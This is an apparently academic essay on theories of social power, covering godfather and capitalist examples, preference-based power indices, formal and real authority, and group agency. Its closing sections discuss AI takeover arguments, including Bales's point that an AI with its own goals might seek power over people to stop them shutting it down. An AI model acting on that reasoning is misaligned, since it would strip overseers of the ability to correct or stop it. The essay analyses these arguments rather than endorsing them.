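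The henchmen may obey because they foresee how the godfather would react if they didn't. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. If the godfather would kill a disloyal henchman, one might say that his power is agential after all. He may also have earned his reputation by killing people. Abizadeh answers that the godfather exercised agential power when he killed them, and that this created the situation in which he now gets his way without acting. Abizadeh concedes that a godfather who has firmly decided to punish any failure is exercising agential power, but another godfather may never have thought about what he would do.

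The henchmen would obey the godfather just the same if they were wrong to think him vengeful, which counts against saying that his power consists in what he would do if someone betrayed him. Abizadeh also describes a figurehead who cannot punish anyone. His men follow what they take to be his wishes because they need some way to coordinate, and they would all suffer if a rival gang brought him down. In another version, the godfather is old and bedridden, his gang has no rivals left, and his men serve him because they cannot imagine any other life.

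Dowding's question suggests that the old man is only lucky, since he could not respond if his henchmen defied him, but Abizadeh's suggests that he has power, because they do whatever he wants. Abizadeh's conclusion is more convincing here, because anyone who hopes to influence the gang should start by persuading the old man. But his power is fragile, and Dowding's question shows that he might lose it if his henchmen stopped cooperating.

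### The capitalist giant

Abizadeh's capitalist giant owns a corporation so large that its departure would ruin the local economy. If taxes rose, he would move it to make more money, not to punish anyone. The government understands this and keeps taxes low without his having to ask.

The answer to Dowding's question is clear, because the owner could respond to a tax rise by leaving. He is powerful, though he may also be lucky not to have to leave. It is harder to say whether taxes would change if his wishes did. The government infers what he wants from his position as a capitalist, not from anything he has said or done. If he secretly came to prefer higher taxes and better schools, ministers would keep assuming that he wanted what owners usually want, and would respond to the change only if they learned of it.

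The henchmen can tell what the godfather himself wants, while the government infers the owner's wishes from his type. The owner's elicitory power is therefore weaker than it looks, though he could make up for this by telling ministers what he wants. Dowding treats giving people information as one way to exercise social power. On his view, an owner who writes to ministers about his plans would be exercising power, while one whose plans they already know would be lucky. This seems too sharp a distinction between two owners who could both carry out the same plan.

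### The farmer with a rainmaking machine

A farmer has a machine that can make it rain on a dry day but cannot stop rain. She needs rain today and plans to switch the machine on if none comes. It rains, so she leaves the machine off.

In Abizadeh's example, someone has a rainmaking machine and would use it if the clouds passed over without raining. It rains, so she leaves the machine off. Abizadeh says that she has brought about the rain without causing it, because she ensured that it would rain. He calls this noncausal power. It is agential and not elicitory, because it depends on her plan and her choice to leave the machine off.

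If she had wanted a dry day, though, it would still have rained. Her wishes make a difference only on days that would otherwise be dry. If it rains naturally on 30 per cent of days and she always wants rain, her luck is 0.3 and her decisiveness 0.7. Barry and Abizadeh can agree about all of this. They disagree only over whether today's rain counts as something she did. A neighbour deciding whether to buy his own machine doesn't need an answer to that question.

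The farmer differs from someone who merely enjoys the weather, because she would have made it rain if nature had not. To see this, we have to imagine that the clouds had brought no rain, rather than that she had wanted something different.

### The owner who cannot move

The hardest case for Abizadeh's account is a small-business owner who would stay whatever the taxes were, because of his family. Hundreds of other small owners would leave if taxes rose, so the government keeps taxes low. This owner's wishes play no part in that. Abizadeh still thinks the owner has power, because taxes would vary with his preferences. If businesses came to need highly educated workers, all the owners, including this one, would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them.

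Taxes vary with this owner's preferences only because the other owners' preferences change at the same time. If he alone came to favour higher taxes, taxes would stay the same. Ingham and Kolodny's rule for the union vote is to leave earlier events as they were. If we apply it here, we change this owner's wishes but not whatever made the others want low taxes, so by this rule he has no power.

Relaxing the rule would make us count too many people as powerful. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, describes a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants, but he may have no power. If we could assume that the master's wishes would have changed whenever the slave's did, outcomes would vary with the slave's preferences, and we would have to call him powerful.

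Abizadeh thinks one use of the concept of power is to identify whom to influence. Winning over the immobile owner would never help to get taxes raised. Winning over a single mobile owner might not be enough, just as persuading one of the three assassins to stop pushing would not save the victim. But winning over enough mobile owners would make a difference, so each of them is worth counting. Abizadeh himself suspects that nobody should resent a person whose power comes only from sharing other people's preferences. It would be simpler to say that the immobile owner is systematically lucky.

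The table compares these cases on three questions. "Changed wishes" means that only the agent's wishes change, though others may respond to that change.

| Agent | Gets the outcome without acting? | Would the outcome follow changed wishes? | Could the agent respond if it failed to come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vengeful godfather | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bedridden godfather | Yes | Yes | No |
| Giant's owner | Yes | Yes, if the government noticed | Yes |
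| Owner who cannot move | Yes | No | No |
| Farmer on a rainy day | Yes, by leaving the machine off | No | Yes |
| Coordinator whose footpath the council repairs | Yes | No | No |

Abizadeh applies the second question strictly to public services. A man who has clean tap water gets what he wants, but if he wanted fermented tea instead, the pipes would still carry water. Abizadeh says that the man benefits systematically but has no power over what comes out of the tap. Yet Abizadeh also says that people in physical hardship would have structural power in a society where everyone gave up their seats to them. A man with a bad leg who preferred to stand would still be offered a seat. He could decline it, but that would be an intentional action. If the man with the tap has no elicitory power, it is unclear why the passenger has any.

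### Whether a power index may use preferences

Economists who measure voting power have had a parallel argument. The question about changed wishes cannot even be asked of the best-known indices, because they take no account of what anyone wants. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that this is how it should be. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, quote their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

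1. Power is an ability to affect outcomes.
2. A person who is disinclined to do something may still be able to do it.
3. We do not normally treat desires as part of an ability.
4. Having an ability is different from exercising it.
5. Therefore, a measure of a person's power over an outcome must not refer to her own preferences about it.

Braham and Holler conclude that power lies only in the game form, meaning the list of what each player can do and what would result. Adding the players' preferences turns a game form into a game. Braham and Holler think we can use these preferences to predict how the players will act, but that they have no bearing on how much power the players have.

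Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reject the first premise. They deny that power has one true definition and think we should choose whichever definition suits the question. They ask why anyone should care what a player could do if doing it would never be rational. Mill's power over his wife is one reason to care, because people who wanted to reform the law needed to know that the power existed.

The second premise is correct about cases like Mill's, but in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) doubt that we can always separate inability from disinclination. Braham and Holler would say that a claustrophobic person lacks the option of taking the lift, while someone who walks upstairs for exercise has it. Napel and Widgrén reply that a strong dislike shades into a phobia. They quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as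 from one in chains.

The distinction holds despite some borderline cases. Someone who climbs the stairs for exercise would take the lift if she wanted to, whereas a claustrophobic person may want to take it and still be unable to do so.

The third premise does not support the conclusion, because an agent's desires can affect what others allow her to do. Napel and Widgrén give the example of Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What he could buy with his oil money depended on what foreign governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. Two equally wealthy rulers could therefore have very different options if foreign governments found one ruler's aims alarming. We would miss this difference if we ignored the rulers' preferences.

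Napel and Widgrén accept that having an ability differs from exercising it, but add that measuring how much power someone has requires more than showing that she has some. Similarly, some kinds of salt dissolve more readily than others, though all are soluble. Measuring power means combining many possible situations. Napel and Widgrén would give more weight to the more likely ones and none to those that could never arise if everyone acted rationally. This goes too far if it excludes a situation merely because the agent herself would never choose it, since that would again make Mill powerless.

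The argument therefore shows that we should not remove an option from an agent's list just because she doesn't want it, but we may still need to know what she wants to draw up the list. The bedridden godfather is the clearest example. He makes no moves, so a list of possible moves shows him as powerless. We see his influence only when we consider what would happen if he wanted something else.

Napel and Widgrén's method can take preferences into account. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004) measures power by how much the outcome would change if a player behaved differently, and then averages over preferences, actions and procedures. In a later application to the European Union, they imagined that a lobbyist had changed one player's preferences, and let the other players reconsider their strategies before comparing the outcomes. Napel and Widgrén say in their reply to Braham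 and Holler that this isn't always the best method. In a general election with fixed party platforms, for example, one voter's wishes hardly affect how anyone else votes, so they agree that preferences can be left out.

### Success as a measure of power

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg measure power by success. In their models, each player has a favourite policy, and they calculate how far the final decision is from that policy. To allow for luck, they average this distance over a wide range of preferences and starting policies, and compare it with the average distance for a dummy, someone who has preferences but no say in the decision.

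In the committee of three, a member's success can be compared with that of a dummy whose views are unrelated to anyone else's and who gets her way half the time. If each colleague agrees with the member half the time, her success is 0.25 above the dummy's, which equals her decisiveness. If they agree with her 90 per cent of the time, the gap grows to 0.49, though her decisiveness is only 0.09. If they agree 10 per cent of the time, the gap is −0.31, as if having a vote were worse than having none. Napel and Widgrén had objected that averaging removes luck only under particular assumptions and that the index could become negative. This example illustrates both problems, although Schmidtchen and Steunenberg measure distances between policies rather than how often a player wins.

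They defend their approach with an example of three legislators who vote in turn on raising their own pay. Each most wants the rise to pass while he votes against it, since constituents dislike politicians who vote themselves more money. That outcome is worth 2 to him. If the rise passes with his support, he gets 1. If it fails, he gets 0 if he opposed it and −1 if he supported it. The first legislator votes against. The rise then passes only if the other two both vote for it, so they do, and he ends up with 2 while they get 1 each. Under a simple count of pivotal positions, all three would be equally powerful.

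The order of voting matters in the example, but the first legislator's advantage depends on what the others want. If we swap the middle two values, each legislator would rather vote against a rise that fails than vote for one that passes. All three then vote against, and going first brings no benefit. An index based on success would show that the first legislator had lost power, though he could still do everything he could do before. More accurately, his position is valuable only when his colleagues want the money enough to vote for the rise themselves.

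### Leaders who have to want the right thing

Asking whether the outcome would still match a person's wishes if those wishes changed separates the godfather from the coordinator with the footpath, but it doesn't settle how large a change to imagine. Suppose a woman leads a walking club whose members will happily take whichever of six routes she suggests. They want to walk on Sunday and would go without her if she preferred to spend the day in the pub. She therefore has power over which route they take, but not over whether they walk.

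Now suppose the members would follow her along only one route, and would stay at home without her because nobody else can read the map. She can decide only whether that walk takes place. The coordinator may be in the same position. Her specialists would help her mend a roof but not rob a bank. If she stopped wanting the roof mended, it would stay unmended, so she has power over that outcome even though the specialists help only because they want it too.

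Such a leader can get the roof mended, even though her followers would desert her if she wanted something else. She could be called powerless only in the sense that she cannot get whatever she wants. POWER measures this broader ability by averaging over goals, which requires specifying which goals count. If we instead imagine a single change of mind, the same leader can look powerful or helpless, depending on whether she switches from one route to another or from the walk to the pub.

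A leader may also adjust her wishes to keep her followers. Suppose a party leader finds out each spring what her members want and sincerely comes to want it by the summer. Her wishes then always match the party's decisions. We could tell who follows whom from a year in which she failed to adjust. She had power over the members if they came round to her view, but was like Braham's slave if they replaced her.

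### Wishes that a helper has shaped

Abizadeh imagines a fanatically religious tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's directives. The tyrant is indifferent to what happens to his subjects, yet Abizadeh says he exercises immense power over them, because he favors both acting as he does and his actions having an effect. If the tyrant wanted to spare a village, his soldiers would spare it, but he will want to only if the adviser tells him to.

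Asking what would happen if the tyrant's wishes changed does not show where those wishes came from. The answer is the same for this tyrant as for one who makes up his own mind. The village would also survive if the adviser wished it to, so the adviser has power too. Abizadeh's account allows for this. He points out that people can gain by influencing what a powerful agent wants, even if the agent then does nothing, as when somebody persuades the godfather to like a particular police officer.

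In other cases, the question does help. Lukes and Haglund stress that the powerful may shape what others want, for example by censoring the news. They cite John Gaventa's study of Appalachian miners, who eventually stopped resisting the mine owners. Contented miners may get everything they now ask for. If they asked for higher wages and the owners refused, that would show that their contentment had not been power.

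The tyrant's soldiers, by contrast, would obey him if he changed his mind. To judge whether his wishes are his own, we need to know what he would have wanted without the adviser. Lukes needs a similar comparison for his claim that power can work by changing people's desires against their "real" interests. Hayward and Lukes recall that critics called this idea arrogantly paternalist or unempirical. Such influence on desires is easier to study when we have a record of the person's earlier wishes, or of similar people who never met the adviser. If the adviser raised the tyrant from infancy, there may be no earlier wishes to compare.

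## Whether the power belongs to the agent, its helpers or the group

The attribution problem arises when several parties have a claim to the same power. The religious adviser who tells the tyrant what to want has some claim to everything the tyrant's soldiers do, but so do the tyrant and the soldiers themselves, without whom nothing would happen. Similarly, in the three-person job, the coordinator's 0.99 chance of finishing with two reliable specialists comes largely from the specialists' work, which we have already counted towards their own power and the team's.

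Part of the problem disappears if we don't add these powers together. Several people can each have the power to get the same roof mended, just as three housemates with keys can each open the same front door. We need shares that add up, such as Shapley and Shubik's, only when there is something to divide, such as a fee.

However, the coordinator needs help to mend a roof, whereas a housemate can use her key without any. Someone might therefore say that the power belongs to the specialists and that the coordinator only has access to it.

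### Choosing, stopping and doing

Suppose a client chooses the design of a house, a planning officer can refuse to approve it, and builders have the skills to put it up. Each has a different kind of power over the outcome, so it would be pointless to ask which of them really has the power. A neighbour who wants a lower roof should talk to the client. If he wants no house at all, he should try the officer, and if he is worried that the walls will fall on his garden, he should find out about the builders.

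Now suppose the coordinator decides which of two roofs to mend on Saturday, and the specialists go wherever she sends them. She can also stop the work by herself, while the specialists can stop it only by leaving together. If we measure power by the best chance of success that a person can give herself, the power to mend roofs is hers, even if she has never laid a tile. By the standard of Hobbes's *De Cive*, which leaves out other people's help, that power belongs to the specialists.

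One person can also keep the right to choose while someone else makes the actual choice. If the coordinator knows nothing about roofs, she may simply approve whichever roof the specialists recommend.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's directors, whom the top executives may dominate. Those executives, in turn, often approve whatever the divisions propose.

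In their model, a principal and an adviser consider several projects that look alike at first. The projects differ in the profit they would bring the principal and in the private benefit, such as useful experience, they would bring the adviser. For each of them, at least one project would be so bad that they would not choose blindly. Both try to find out more. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the adviser succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because she expects to gain something from it and cannot name a better one. If both fail, no project goes ahead.

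Suppose the principal is informed with probability 0.3 and the adviser, independently, with probability 0.8. Let α be the principal's expected profit from the adviser's favourite project, as a fraction of her profit from her own favourite. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they have the same favourite.

| Who is informed | Probability | Who chooses | Principal's return |
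|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, with or without the adviser | 0.3 | The principal | 1 |
| Only the adviser | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | The adviser | α |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Nobody | 0 |

The adviser has real authority in 56 per cent of cases, although the principal could reject any of his proposals. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, her expected return is

0.3 + 0.56α.

If their interests agree perfectly, this is 0.86, almost three times what she would get without him. It falls to 0.58 if α is 0.5 and to about 0.36 if α is 0.1. The adviser chooses equally often in all three cases. We can reasonably count his knowledge towards her power when α is high, but when α is low he is mostly using her right to decide for his own purposes.

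Her formal authority makes a difference only when both are informed, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If she gave him the right to decide and nothing else changed, she would lose 0.24 × (1 − α), or 0.12 when α is 0.5. But he would probably work harder to inform himself, since Aghion and Tirole show that an adviser has more reason to do so when nobody can overrule him.

A principal can get some of this benefit by checking less, without giving up her right to decide. Suppose her chance of being informed falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the adviser responds by raising his from 0.8 to 0.9. He now has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of cases, and her return is 0.2 + 0.72α, which is higher than before if α is above 0.625. She would then choose less often but get more of what she wants, so whether she has lost power depends on whether power means her control over the decision or her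 success.

The adviser may also have a reason to keep her ignorant. In one version of the model, he can tell her something that would make her own investigation easier. If she learns more, he will have to accept her favourite project more often, but he will less often be left with nothing when he has found nothing himself. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains by telling her only if the value to him of her favourite project, as a fraction of the value of his own, is greater than his chance of being informed. With the figures above, that fraction would have to be more than 80 per cent. An adviser whose interests differ sharply from hers would keep quiet, and some of his real authority would come from withholding help.

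### Helpers who act for someone else's sake

Aghion and Tirole mostly take the agreement between the two people's interests as fixed. Another approach is to suppose that a helper comes to care about what somebody else wants. De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, proposes that A has power over B if A can get B to do something for A's sake that B would not otherwise do. Each player starts with a utility of his own, a number for how good each outcome is for him. A player under the influence of others acts to maximise a mixture:

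U = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the players' own utilities and the weights c₁ to cₙ add up to 1. De Luca calls the weight that a player gives to his own utility his freedom.

Influence can pass from one person to another. Suppose a specialist gives the coordinator's wishes half the weight in his decisions, and his assistant gives the specialist's wishes half the weight in hers. Half of the specialist's influence on the assistant comes from the coordinator, so the coordinator has a quarter of the weight in the assistant's decisions, the specialist has a quarter and the assistant has half. De Luca calculates each person's total power by adding up their weight in everybody's decisions, including their own. The coordinator's total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, the specialist's is 0.75 and the assistant's is 0.5.

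These figures add up to 3, the number of people, because the weights in each person's decisions add up to 1. The method therefore counts nobody's decisions twice, but it doesn't solve the attribution problem because it divides loyalty rather than achievement. The figures would be the same whether the assistant was a master roofer or had no roofing experience.

De Luca notes that a servant of two masters can act like a free player if the masters' wishes cancel out. Suppose a servant gives a weight of 0.4 to each master and 0.2 to himself. One master wants the window open and the other wants it shut, and each gets a utility of 1 if he has his way and −1 if he does not. The servant likes fresh air and has the same utilities as the first master. The value to him of opening the window is

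0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2,

while shutting it is worth −0.2. He opens it, and he would have shut it if he had disliked draughts. His freedom is only 0.2, but he decides the matter. If the second master felt twice as strongly, opening the window would be worth −0.2 and the servant would shut it.

Whether a servant is really free when his two masters disagree depends on why he obeys them. If he is equally fond of both, he can do as he likes with a clear conscience, but if each would beat him for disobedience, he can only choose which one beats him. De Luca deliberately sets motives aside, so the weights are the same in both cases.

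De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, illustrates a related omission with a game in which God decides whether a man is saved. The man has no choices to make, and God gains nothing either way. The only influence that could change the result would be the man's influence over God, if God came to act for the man's sake. Yet if anyone has power in this game, it is God. De Luca therefore adds a second measure, potential power, which is how much A could change B's welfare by favouring or harming B. God's potential power over the man is total, and the man has none over God. This measure is close to Emerson's idea that power comes from other people's dependence.

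*Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca 2025) connects these measures with two traditions: political economy, where having power means being favoured by others, as when workers enrich their employer, and the theory of voting indices, where it means being able to favour others. One of the paper's formulas measures the share of the possible variation in B's payoff that A controls alone, by switching from helping B as much as possible to harming B as much as possible. If everyone in the three-person job wants it done, this formula, like Li and Dennis's measure, gives the coordinator complete power over each specialist's payoff and gives neither specialist any power over hers.

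The two measures can therefore disagree about willing helpers. Specialists who want the roof mended for their own reasons give her wishes no weight, so by the 2023 definition she has no power over them. Dahl's measure had the same problem with the specialist who would come whether she called him or not. A theory of acting for another's sake explains little about the many teams whose members happen to want the same thing.

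### Groups that decide

De Luca thinks a decision always belongs to some individual, even if its purpose is shared. But the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think some groups make decisions of their own. On their account, an agent needs goals, beliefs (or something like them), and the capacity to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. A group meets these conditions if its members are organised so that its judgements and goals stay reasonably consistent as new questions arise.

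Voting on every question by majority is not enough, because the results can be inconsistent. Suppose the three roofers agree to work on Saturday if and only if the weather will be dry, the tiles will have arrived and the client will be at home. The coordinator doubts only that the weather will be dry, the first specialist only that the tiles will have arrived, and the second only that the client will be at home. Each condition therefore passes by two votes to one, but all three roofers vote against working. The group would then hold that every condition was met and that it should not work, which contradicts its own rule.

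They could avoid this by voting only on the conditions and accepting whatever follows. They would then go to work on Saturday, although every one of them thinks it is a mistake. It makes more sense to say that the group made that decision, by a procedure they all accepted, than to say that any individual did. Yet each of them could have stopped it by changing one vote, which would have turned a majority for one of the conditions into a majority against it. So even when a group chooses the outcome, each member may be able to stop it, and the work still depends on the members' skills.

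A group can have a power without being an agent. Suppose several people on a beach could save a swimmer by linking arms, but they aren't an agent because they have no shared procedure for forming beliefs or goals. If none of them could get the others to form a chain, only the group has the power to save the swimmer, and only in the sense that its members could do it together. If one of them could organise the rest by shouting, that person has the power too. When a group is an agent, we can also ask it to act, and perhaps blame it if it refuses.

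The case for attributing a choice to the group alone is strongest when replacing any one member would not change the choice. For example, an insurance company may keep refusing a certain kind of claim after everyone who wrote the rule has retired. But we should be careful about saying that "the company decided" when one manager made a recommendation and everyone above her approved it without reading it. Aghion and Tirole would say that she had real authority over the decision.

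### Ants, colonies and the search for power

Who has the power also matters in a dispute about whether capable agents will seek it. Some people expect advanced AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Others disagree, arguing from evolution that ants, termites and humans succeeded mainly because they cooperate in large numbers. Ants and termites are a small minority of insect species but make up a large part of the world's insects by weight, and humans dominate other large animals. On this view, the most successful agents in the future may be those that cooperate rather than those that seek power.

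The success in this argument belongs to the colony, not to the individual ant. A worker ant usually leaves no offspring and may die defending the nest. Her colony's spread is weak evidence of what she can achieve, or of whether an individual with its own goals would do well to copy her. Colonies also fight one another, so cooperation within a group can help it conquer its neighbours.

The argument also treats cooperating and seeking power as mutually exclusive. If power includes what an agent can achieve with others' help, an organiser who recruits willing members to her union is doing both. One reply is to define the terms more narrowly, so that cooperating means looking for dealings that benefit both sides, and seeking power means trying to win contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent then cannot do both in the same dealing, though it could still cooperate with its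 allies to defeat its rivals.

The narrower definitions also describe a different kind of power from the one in the prediction about AI systems. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that this prediction is basically about power-to. He uses Carlsmith's definition of power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Willing partners help with most objectives, so an agent seeking power in this sense would often have reason to cooperate. The success of ants and humans is therefore not evidence against the prediction, though it may be evidence about how such an agent would behave.

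### Power that people hand over

Bales uses the distinction between power-to and power-over to examine the argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain in power is always another's loss. The last premise holds for some kinds of power over others but not for power-to. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, and her patients can do more as well. Showing that people would lose power requires further premises, for instance that AI systems would take resources that people need or use their abilities to control people.

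One premise Bales lists is that people will voluntarily hand a great deal of power to AI systems with goals of their own. He mentions systems that already trade shares, drive cars and operate military drones, but he doesn't argue for the premise at length. He also considers existing arguments for a takeover speculative.

Carlsmith's definition raises the attribution problem again. Suppose an investor allows a program to trade with £10,000 of her money. Money counts as power under this definition, and it now helps the program pursue its goal, but it still belongs to her. The program chooses the trades, and she can stop them. If it trades better than she could and pursues what she wants, she has gained power-to by handing over the task, just as the principal gains from a good adviser when α is high. Bales gives a similar example, taken from the philosopher Amy Allen, of an honourable basketball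 coach who decides how the team will train and who will play where. The players consent, and the coach uses this power over them to improve their skills, so it would be wrong to say that the coach's power disempowers them.

The investor's position would be worse if she could no longer stop the program. Bales describes one way people could lose such control. A system with its own goals might seek power over them because they might otherwise shut it down.

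### Held or lent

On one view, a power is only lent if somebody else can take it back. The investor then keeps her power as long as she can withdraw her money, and the program only borrows that power. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, similarly argue that formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She can still delegate informally, through an understanding that both sides have reason to keep. Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, allow for contracts that give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision.

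Such an understanding can protect a subordinate quite well. Suppose a boss would gain £5,000 by overruling a manager once, but the manager would then stop bringing her ideas worth £1,000 a month to her. If they will work together for another year, she should keep her word. If he retires in three months, she has no financial reason to keep it, unless her other managers are watching. His authority is much safer in the first case, although his legal position is the same in both.

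Suppose a finance minister can dismiss an adviser with a one-line letter, but he is the only person who understands the system that collects the country's taxes. If he left, the government would lose £50 million before anyone could replace him. If the minister has no other way to control him, he can get his way on any matter worth less than £50 million to her, even though his power is lent according to the simple test.

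Aghion and Tirole's idea of contingent delegation describes the adviser's position better. A principal lets somebody act without prior approval but can step in afterwards at a cost, and she does so only when his choice would cost her more than stepping in. Their example is a president whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. The cost of taking a power back therefore measures how far its holder can go against the wishes of the person who gave it. The adviser must still be careful because small losses add up. If his choices cost the minister £1 million a month and she expects to stay in office for more than fifty months, she should dismiss him now, because her total losses would exceed the cost of dismissing him.

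The adviser has the power to set tax policy for as long as the minister leaves him in place, just as a person who borrows a car can drive it to the coast, whoever owns it. The minister can take the power back if she is willing to accept the consequences, but if that meant he didn't hold it, hardly anyone who works through others would hold any power. The specialists could refuse to help the coordinator, and the old godfather's henchmen could walk out.

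She can also make her adviser cheaper to dismiss by training a second one. Suppose this cuts the cost of dismissing him from £50 million to £1 million. He still chooses the tax policy, and his abilities haven't changed. But he can now defy her only on matters worth less than £1 million to her, and he may start asking what she wants.
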